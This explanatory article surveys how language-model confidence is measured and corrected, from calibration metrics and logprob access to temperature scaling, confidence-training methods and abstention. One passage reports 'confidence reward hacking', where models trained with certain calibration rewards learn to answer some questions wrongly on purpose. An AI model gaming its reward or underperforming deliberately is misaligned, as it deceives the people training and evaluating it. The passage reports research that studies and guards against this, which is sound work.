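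To measure agreement among samples, Mahaut and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 1 and used another model to score how much each pair agreed. For one-word answers, the share of the most common answer is enough. An atypical answer can score very high on this measure. On the car wash question, for example, 33 models never gave the answer "drive".

Semantic entropy deals with differences in wording. Kuhn and colleagues argued in 2023 that answers with the same meaning should count as one. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

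$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings. Suppose a model gives a mountain's height ten times, four times as "1,611 m", four times as "1611 metres" and twice as "1,622 m". Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.05. Grouping the first two gives shares of 80% and 20% and an entropy of 0.50, which better reflects how much the answers differ in meaning.

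Grouping helps less with one-word answers. "Yes" may refer to any December in one run and to December 2016 in another, but both answers fall into the same group because their text is identical. To separate them, we would have to ask for a full sentence that names the year, which changes the prompt.

Probes, like the logit lens, use a model's internal vectors. Mahaut and colleagues trained a small network on vectors from the 24th layer of each model to predict whether a statement was true. They used about 54,000 statements, half of them true, and made the false ones by swapping in a wrong item of the same kind, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". Outsiders can't use either method on GPT-4.1. Labelling the training data for a probe on the month questions would also be a problem, because someone would have to decide whether the statement about Obama in December counts as true.

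### Who still returns logprobs

Token probabilities are harder to get for the newest models than for GPT-4.1. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, tells them to remove logprobs from their requests unless reasoning is set to "none". Neither GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, nor GPT-6.1 Sol has that option.

| Model | Logprobs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes, up to 20 tokens per position |
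| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning set to "none" |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| Claude, through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface | No, the interface ignores the request |
| Gemini, through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface | No, as of 2025 |
| Grok (xAI) | Up to 8 tokens, as of 2025 |
| DeepSeek, through its own API | Up to 20 tokens, as of 2025 |
| Open-weight models on one's own computer | The whole vocabulary |

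The entry for Claude comes from Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes an interface for programs written for OpenAI's models. Most unsupported settings produce no error there, so a program can request logprobs from Claude and not receive any. For JSON output, the page refers programmers to a feature of Claude's native API, but it gives no alternative for logprobs, which suggests that the native API doesn't return them either.

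The information on Gemini is weaker. It comes from a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, and covers only the OpenAI-compatible interface. Gemini's native API may differ.

Requests for logprobs may fail even on OpenAI models that accept them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All of them returned the logprob of the token they wrote, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when one user asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from GPT-5.4-mini. Without the alternatives, we would know the probability of "Yes" if the model wrote "Yes", but not how the remaining probability was divided between "No" and "Year?".

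Access to token log probabilities (logprobs) was already limited in 2025. Chauvin and colleagues found that year that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. The main way to measure Astra's confidence without access to its internals is now to ask it the same question repeatedly.

Betley's measurement can still be repeated. OpenAI's API reference still lists the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 that he used, with no shutdown date. It also lists two versions of GPT-4o without one. GPT-5, the third OpenAI model in his comparison, is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, so any rerun on it would have to finish before then. The rerun would also have to count answers, because GPT-5 rejects requests for logprobs, according to the forum thread.

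## How calibration is measured and how language models score

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Confidence here can mean either token probability, such as 99% for "Yes", or the confidence the model states. We can only measure calibration over a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't show whether 80% was the appropriate confidence.

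### Scoring a set of answers

Researchers usually sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculate the share of correct answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that share against the bin's average confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it.

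The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ their accuracy and average confidence. Take 100 invented answers in three bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
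|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. The model's average confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 73%, so it is overconfident by 8 points overall. The ECE is larger because the model is underconfident in the last bin, and gaps in opposite directions don't cancel in the formula.

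The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The 100 answers in the table have a Brier score of about 0.20.

Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. If the model in the table gave every answer 73% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. That requires right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC, also written AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is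 perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence. The model in the table has an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.5 for a model that gives every answer 73%.

Conversely, a model can be miscalibrated and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, describe a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its AUC is 1, although neither confidence level matches its accuracy at that level.

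### Before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Plaut and colleagues point out that this well-known result applies to models without post-training, all from a single series. The one post-trained model that Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined was quite badly calibrated. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) similarly described good calibration before post-training and worse calibration after it.

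Plaut and colleagues tested 15 post-trained models, including GPT-4o, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the token probability of the letter each model chose. Most models gave probabilities above 95% even to groups of answers that were only about 60% correct.

More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, but they were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Among Meta's open-weight models, for example, Llama 3.1 had a much lower calibration error than Llama 3, although the two answered about the same number of questions correctly. So a token probability of 99% from one of these models doesn't mean a 1% risk of error, even if an answer at 99% is usually more likely to be right than one at 70%.

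*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the answers of six open-weight models to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, before and after post-training. The post-trained versions received each question in the usual chat format.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
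|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but less well calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 0.158. The increase was still 0.131 when the post-trained models got the questions without the chat format, so post-training itself caused most of it. These ECE values are calculated from the probabilities of all four options, so they aren't directly comparable with those from studies that score only the model's chosen answer.

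### The same answers in two contexts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the text before an answer affects its calibration. They asked five open-weight models questions from four datasets, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model wrote its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answers, stated confidence and grades fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probabilities. For answers of several tokens, they averaged the logprobs.

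| Measure | Token probability after the bare question | Token probability in the original prompt | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 | – |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| AUC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence appears better than token probabilities at picking out right answers when the probabilities are read after the bare question, but worse when they are read in the original prompt, even though the answers are the same. Since the AUC depends only on how the answers rank, the prompt must have changed their order as well as the general level of confidence.

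The two ECE values are almost identical, but the errors are mostly in opposite directions. Average confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 in the original prompt. ECE alone does not show whether confidence is too high or too low.

The figure is probably low because chat models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a short answer even if the model can answer correctly. This fits the results, since much of the change appeared as soon as the prompt asked for only a short answer. Betley's prompts for the month questions also asked for only a short answer, and he measured the probabilities under the same prompts that had produced the answers. Measuring them this way is more informative, but it is also how all of Kim and Kang's combinations came out overconfident.

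Measured calibration also depends on how answers are graded. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer instead of accepting answers that contained it, average accuracy fell by about 11 points. This changed the difference in ECE between stated confidence and the token probabilities read after the bare question by 0.181. Other ways of calculating ECE changed that difference by at most 0.027. Their main results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They found the same effect in models with up to 72 billion, but did not test closed models or let any model reason before answering.

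### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed each of the four options for an MMLU question either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They then asked for the model's confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as a verbal grade from "very low" to "very high".

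On average, the six models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer, depending on the form, when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was about 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers, and about 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's. Average confidence in an option presented as the model's own was therefore between 50% and 79%, when it should have been 25%.

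The researchers put all four options in the model's turn, including those it would never have picked, so most of these "own" answers were not ones the model had chosen. They explain the result by saying that a model treats its earlier text as something it must have had good reason to write. A smaller test on GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, showed the same pattern, with increases of 8 to 22 points.

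Kim and Kang found a smaller bias that can't come from the layout of the conversation. On questions a model had got wrong, it was about 4 points more confident in its own wrong answer than in another model's, although the prompt didn't indicate which model had written either answer. Models may therefore favor answers they agree with as well as answers that appear under their name. In the same study, a right answer got only about 6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one on average, and in 22% of pairs it got less.

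Both biases would inflate a model's confidence in its "Yes" about Obama if we asked how sure it was right after it answered. Challenging the answer isn't a reliable way to measure confidence either. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told models that their answers were incorrect and checked whether they were more likely to keep the ones they were more confident in. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that higher confidence always went with a greater likelihood of keeping the answer, GPT-4o averaged 0.84. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 0.44, and its score was negative on one set of questions. Gemini's defense of its "Yes" about mammoths is therefore weak evidence that it was confident when it first answered.

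Pal and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of future events and then had them bet on those events. Each model bet on the side its own probabilities favored at most 79% of the time. Good calibration didn't ensure that a model's bets matched its probabilities, so even a well-calibrated probability may be a poor guide to what a model will do.

### Hard and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this "hard-easy effect" since at least the 1970s. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

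One of the sets, which the researchers wrote themselves, lets them vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability. The models were overconfident for the 1-year range, with average confidence of 34.2% against a true probability of 9.6%, and underconfident for the 20-year range, at 80.5% against 92.0%. Between those two ranges, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points and average confidence by only 46.

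Any system whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty will show this pattern, whether or not it has humanlike motives. Models that reason before answering adjusted their confidence better. Their average ECE on the life-expectancy questions was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models, although their guesses were only slightly better.

Michael and colleagues tested no people and relied on older research for the comparison. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both models and people. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a public database, so that models were unlikely to have seen the questions in training. Five models answered all 10,000, and people recruited online each answered ten questions from a sample of 2,000.

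| | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 61% | 94% | 33 points |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |

The difference in accuracy between people and models was smallest when they were certain. People who were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, and GPT-4o about 80%. The gap grew as confidence fell. At 90% confidence, GPT-4o was right only about 54% of the time and people about 76%, according to the lines Sun and colleagues fitted to their data. People who said they were 50% sure were right slightly more than half the time.

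People and models were also unsure about different questions. The correlation between people's average confidence in a question and the models' was only 0.08. At least for questions of this kind, a model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether people would find the question easy.

In a second experiment, people could revise their answers after seeing a model's. Their accuracy rose by about 6 to 7 points, but their overconfidence also rose, by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 when they saw its stated confidence too.

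### Are models most confident when they make things up?

The models in Sun and colleagues' study were overconfident, but their accuracy rose with their confidence. Mason and Anand (2026) report the opposite in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They asked four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters how confident they were in their answers, and found AUCs between 0.28 and 0.36. Ignoring ties, when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher stated confidence roughly two thirds of the time.

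The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, since both studies include Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The difference in questions is a more likely cause. Each of Sun and colleagues' questions has a correct answer, and a model errs by picking the other option. Mason and Anand include questions about things that don't exist, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, which a model should decline to answer. They report that confidence was highest when models invented plausible answers to such questions and only moderate for true facts.

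Both findings can hold for the same model. Suppose it gives 50 right answers at 70% confidence, 15 wrong answers to ordinary questions at 60%, and 35 invented answers at 90%. Among the ordinary questions, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUC is 1. With the invented answers included, each right answer has higher confidence than only 15 of the 50 wrong ones, and the AUC falls to 0.30. The AUC of a mixed set depends heavily on how many questions of each kind it contains.

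This reconciliation is only a possibility, because Mason and Anand's evidence for the reversal is hard to assess. They describe their main test in detail, including that half of its 200 questions have no answer, but they don't describe the test of stated confidence or the questions that gave the range of 0.28 to 0.36. They also contradict themselves on whether token probabilities are more or less spread out when a model invents something. Sun and colleagues document their design much better, but they found that GPT-4o's stated confidence explained only about 7% of the variation in whether its answers were right.

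The Obama question is neither kind. It has an answer under every reading, so a model doesn't need to invent one, and answering it doesn't require combining obscure facts.

### Ten wrong answers in a thousand

A perfectly calibrated model could still give answers like GPT-4.1's. Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions, each with 99% confidence, and gets 990 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, so its ECE is zero, and its Brier score is 0.0099, which is very good. But its ten errors could be on the only ten questions that name a month but no year, if we score those questions as referring to the latest such month. The model would then be 99% confident and wrong on every question of that kind.

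| Questions | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| With a month but no year | 10 | 99% | 0% | 0.99 |
| The rest | 990 | 99% | 100% | 0.01 |

The model is slightly underconfident on the 990 other questions, which exactly offsets its complete failure on the ten. Its confidence is 99% on every question, so it can't be used to identify the failures, and the AUC is 0.5. The absolute values in the ECE don't prevent the offsetting, because all 1,000 answers fall in the same bin and the formula compares only the bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

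Measuring calibration separately for each type of question would expose the problem with only a few examples of each. If each answer had an independent 1% risk of error, the probability of getting ten out of ten questions of one type wrong would be $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$. But we have to define the type by the wording of the questions before we look at the results, because any model that makes ten mistakes will have an accuracy of 0% on a group made up of those ten.

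Most calibration tests would not include such questions. Plaut and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because these have exactly one correct answer. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 replies such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them. A test that excluded such replies might also have excluded replies like GPT-5's "Unclear" or "Year?"

### When there is no agreed right answer

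The example of the 1,000 questions assumes that "Yes" is wrong, but for the Obama question that depends on the grader's reading. If a model gives "Yes" a confidence of 99%, the same response has a squared error of 0.0001 when the grader means any December and 0.9801 when the grader means the latest one.

Adding the year would give the question one right answer, but the score would no longer reflect how the model understands "in December".

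Another option is to compare the model's probabilities with a human baseline. If 90% of people said "No" and a model gave "No" a probability of 1%, the gap would be 89 percentage points. This would measure how atypical the answer is, but not calibration in the usual sense, because a model would also score badly for being right where most people are wrong.

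## Methods for correcting a model's confidence

Researchers have several ways to match a model's confidence to its accuracy, from dividing its scores by a constant to retraining it. Nobody has reported trying any of them on the month questions, but we know how each one works, so we can often predict its effect on GPT-4.1's "Yes" about Obama.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest method leaves the model alone and adjusts its probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one fitted number, $\tau$, before applying the softmax function:

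$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as sampling temperature, but it doesn't change how the software draws tokens. The scaled probability serves only as a better estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Wang and colleagues credit the method to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues on neural networks that sort inputs into fixed classes.

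Fitting $\tau$ requires a set of questions with known answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used 1,000 four-option trivia questions and chose the value that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). For GPT-4o, the best value was 4.1, with an ECE of 0.046. They had GPT-4o's logprobs but not its raw scores. Logprobs work just as well because the two differ by a constant that cancels in the formula.

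If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 99.9% and "No" 0.1%, the gap between their scores is about 6.9. Dividing the scores by a fitted temperature of 2.5 shrinks the gap to about 2.8 and lowers the probability of "Yes" to about 94%. With GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1, the probability falls to about 84%. But no positive temperature can reverse the order of the two answers, so "Yes" remains the model's answer.

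The correction also depends on which questions the developer uses to fit it. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, where confidence and accuracy were both 99%, the best value of $\tau$ is 1, so the ten wrong answers keep their 99% confidence. Fitting a separate $\tau$ to those ten wouldn't help much either, because even an infinitely large value would only bring both possible answers to 50%.

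### Teaching a model to write a better percentage

Other methods train the model to state a more accurate confidence. Most use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the stated confidence matches the probability that the answer is right. The Brier score, which uses squared error, is one example. If a model's answers to some type of question are right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an average squared error of 0.21. Stating 99% gives 0.29, and stating 50% gives 0.25.

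Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply this rule to the percentage that a model writes after its answer. The model first answers a question and begins to write its confidence. At the point where the number comes next, the program reads the raw scores of the 101 tokens from "0" to "100" and turns them into probabilities $q_0, \ldots, q_{100}$. It then checks whether the answer was right and calculates the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

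$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(o - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is wrong and the model gives a 90% probability to writing "99" and 10% to writing "50", the loss is about 0.91. Training then makes the model more likely to write low numbers after answers like this. Over many questions, the lowest loss comes from writing the percentage closest to the true chance of being right, so nobody has to supply a correct confidence for each question.

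Li and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
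| Ministral (8B) | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The averages combine very different results from the individual sets. Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on StrategyQA, whose questions have unstated reasoning steps. A model trained on ordinary trivia might therefore improve very little on questions with an unstated year.

The method can also correct the confidence of a model that outsiders can't retrain. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own.

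The loss applies only to the percentage, so a model trained this way might still write "Yes" about Obama but follow it with a lower number. This would require training questions of this kind and a grader who marks "Yes" as wrong. A lower number could change the answer indirectly if the model is made to reconsider answers it is unsure of. In one test, the researchers had models keep any answer with more than 50% confidence, which would include a "Yes" at 99%, and reconsider those with less. The retrained Qwen model gained more accuracy from this than the versions trained with other methods.

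### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence together

Reinforcement learning has a model produce many answers and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. When developers train models to reason, the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the model's stated confidence $c$:

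$$R = o - (c - o)^2$$

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states exactly that, the average penalty is $p(1-p)$. The average reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 60% would score −0.24 on average. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0, which is better.

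Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards encourage it. If the penalty is multiplied by $k$, an honest answer earns $p - kp(1-p)$ on average. This is never negative when $k$ is at most 1. But when $k$ is 2, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.12, so a model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. A logarithmic penalty has the same problem on sufficiently hard questions, however little weight it has, because it grows without limit as the confidence stated in a wrong answer approaches 100%. Tan and colleagues report that models learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose when the reward allows it. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) also uses a logarithmic reward, but applies it only to the confidence a model states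 in an answer it has already given, so it doesn't train the choice of answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions, sometimes removing the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested it on those questions and six other sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
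| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the confidence penalty barely reduced accuracy. It also improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, whereas the ordinary reward worsened it. But the ECE on those questions was still large, at 0.21, and the near-perfect 0.03 applies only to the kind of question used in training.

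Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change a model's answer, because part of the reward is for a correct answer. Suppose a model is trained on questions that name a month but no year, and users meant the most recent one nine times out of ten. For the Obama question, "No" with 90% confidence would earn 0.81 on average, and "Yes" with 10% confidence only 0.01. The model would learn both the usual reading and how often that reading is wrong. If the grader accepted any December as the one meant, the same method would reinforce "Yes".

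### Asking for a distribution over answers

Retraining isn't always necessary. Wang and colleagues changed only the prompt, asking for one answer, two guesses or a full distribution. These are their results for GPT-4.1 on three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly medical, and on two sets of open questions:

| What the model gives | Multiple choice: accuracy | AUC | ECE | Open questions: accuracy | AUC | ECE |
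|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a probability | 72.0% | 0.648 | 0.263 | 67.2% | 0.679 | 0.277 |
| Two guesses, each with a probability | 71.3% | 0.734 | 0.178 | 64.8% | 0.705 | 0.186 |
| A full distribution | 71.4% | 0.760 | 0.136 | 66.9% | 0.718 | 0.100 |

The distribution prompt roughly halved GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions and cut it by almost two thirds on open ones. Accuracy hardly changed, so the prompt mainly improved how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

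Much of the gain came from making the probabilities add up to one, because assigning some probability to each alternative leaves less for the model's top answer. Without that requirement, GPT-4.1's ECE rose from 0.136 to 0.223 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.100 to 0.175 on open ones. Removing the "None of the above" option raised the ECE on open questions to 0.126.

Wang and colleagues also combined the prompt with Damani and colleagues' reward, giving a reward of −1 to any distribution that didn't add up to one. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters trained this way had an ECE of 0.093 on open questions, compared with 0.254 when the same training used a single stated confidence.

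Asking a model for a distribution can hurt its performance when a question doesn't lend itself to several candidate answers. On olympiad mathematics problems, this prompt reduced the small Qwen model's accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and worsened its calibration. Reinforcement learning reversed most of the decline.

On the Obama question, GPT-4.1 would have to list "No", but it might still assign it only 2% if it gives the latest December as little weight when listing answers as when picking one. A distribution over "Yes" and "No" also assumes that only one can be right, although each is right under its own reading of the question. Asking for the possible readings, with a probability and an answer for each, would be more informative. "None of the above" could then cover readings that the model didn't list.

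### Training a model to give several answers

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. When a question can have several right answers, the confidences may add up to more than one, so a model could in principle be sure of all three.

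The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for three tasks. The first asks for plausible diagnoses based on a patient's symptoms, and several may count as right. The second uses HotpotQA questions that have one right answer but are missing information. The third asks for short programs. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to give one answer and its confidence in that answer, then sampled it three times.

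| Task | Right answers per set of three: one-answer training | Three-answer training | ECE of the top answer: one-answer training | Three-answer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Programs | 0.89 | 1.38 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The three-answer model found more right answers on every task. On the diagnoses, it used 510 tokens to give three answers, compared with 1,378 for three separate samples. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained to give one answer.

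The model's calibration on HotpotQA was also much worse. The right answer was among its three answers less than 30% of the time, so the three confidences should have added up to well under 100%. But they tended to add up to 100%, even after training. The model might have assigned the remaining probability to an explicit "None of the above" option, like the one in Wang and colleagues' prompt.

In a related test, training a model to give a single answer narrowed its output. Without any reward for confidence, 30 diagnoses from the model trained to give one answer included about four distinct diagnoses on average, compared with about eight for the model trained to give three. If post-training similarly makes a model less likely to consider a second reading of a question, resampling would seldom reveal that reading, but a prompt or reward that requires several answers might. This is still a guess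 for the month questions, because none of the three tasks has an answer that depends on an unstated date.

### When several answers are right

Most confidence measures assume that each question has one right answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, show that these measures can underrate correct answers when a question has several. Suppose someone asks a model 20 times to name an over-the-counter headache drug. It names ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen 6 times and something wrong twice. The model is right in 90% of runs, but measuring confidence by agreement among samples gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 30%.

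The researchers built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions about awards, political offices, rivers and three other subjects. Equal numbers of questions have one, two, four and six right answers. The questions follow fixed templates, such as asking for one person who won a certain award between two given years, so the number of right answers can vary while the difficulty of the subject stays similar.

They tested 15 confidence measures on models from four families. The results for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters are typical:

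| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 77.6% | 76.4% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Accuracy rose with the number of right answers a question had, while all three kinds of confidence fell. Agreement among samples fell most steeply. The drop was also steeper in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion one (15 points versus 6), probably because a model that knows more of the right answers spreads its samples over more of them.

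One method adds up the token probabilities of the sampled answers instead of looking only at the most common answer. If a model divides its probability between two drugs, the sum stays high. If it is guessing among hundreds of names, each name it produces has a low probability, so the sum is low. On the full mix of questions, this method had a slightly higher AUC than agreement among samples (0.767 compared with 0.753). On questions with one right answer, the two methods performed almost equally well (0.805 and 0.802).

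This method raises confidence that is too low because the model has several good answers, whereas in the Obama case GPT-4.1's confidence in one answer seems too high. Its sum for a yes-or-no question would be close to 100% however the model divided its probability, since "Yes" and "No" together take nearly all of it. The right answers in MACE are also all right under the same reading of the question. Ibuprofen and acetaminophen can both be good answers for the same person, but an answer about 2011 doesn't help someone who asks about the latest December.

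### Declining to answer

If a model's confidence is informative, the model can use it to decide when not to answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models already do this. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions and recorded its confidence, which they corrected by temperature scaling. It got 63.7% right. They then added a fifth option for declining to answer and falsely warned the model that some questions might have no right answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

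GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase was the best predictor of which questions it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or subject. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

The third phase required access to a model's internals, so the researchers switched to Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model. They averaged its internal vectors over 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones, and added the difference to the vectors while the model worked on new questions. Without any push, the model declined to answer 28.2% of questions. Pushing towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%, and pushing towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%.

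This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, but the researchers sorted the questions by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its probability of declining. The difference between the two averages may therefore partly represent a tendency to decline, in which case adding it would change how often the model declines even if confidence is not the cause.

In the last phase, GPT-4o was told to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, such as 50%. It declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

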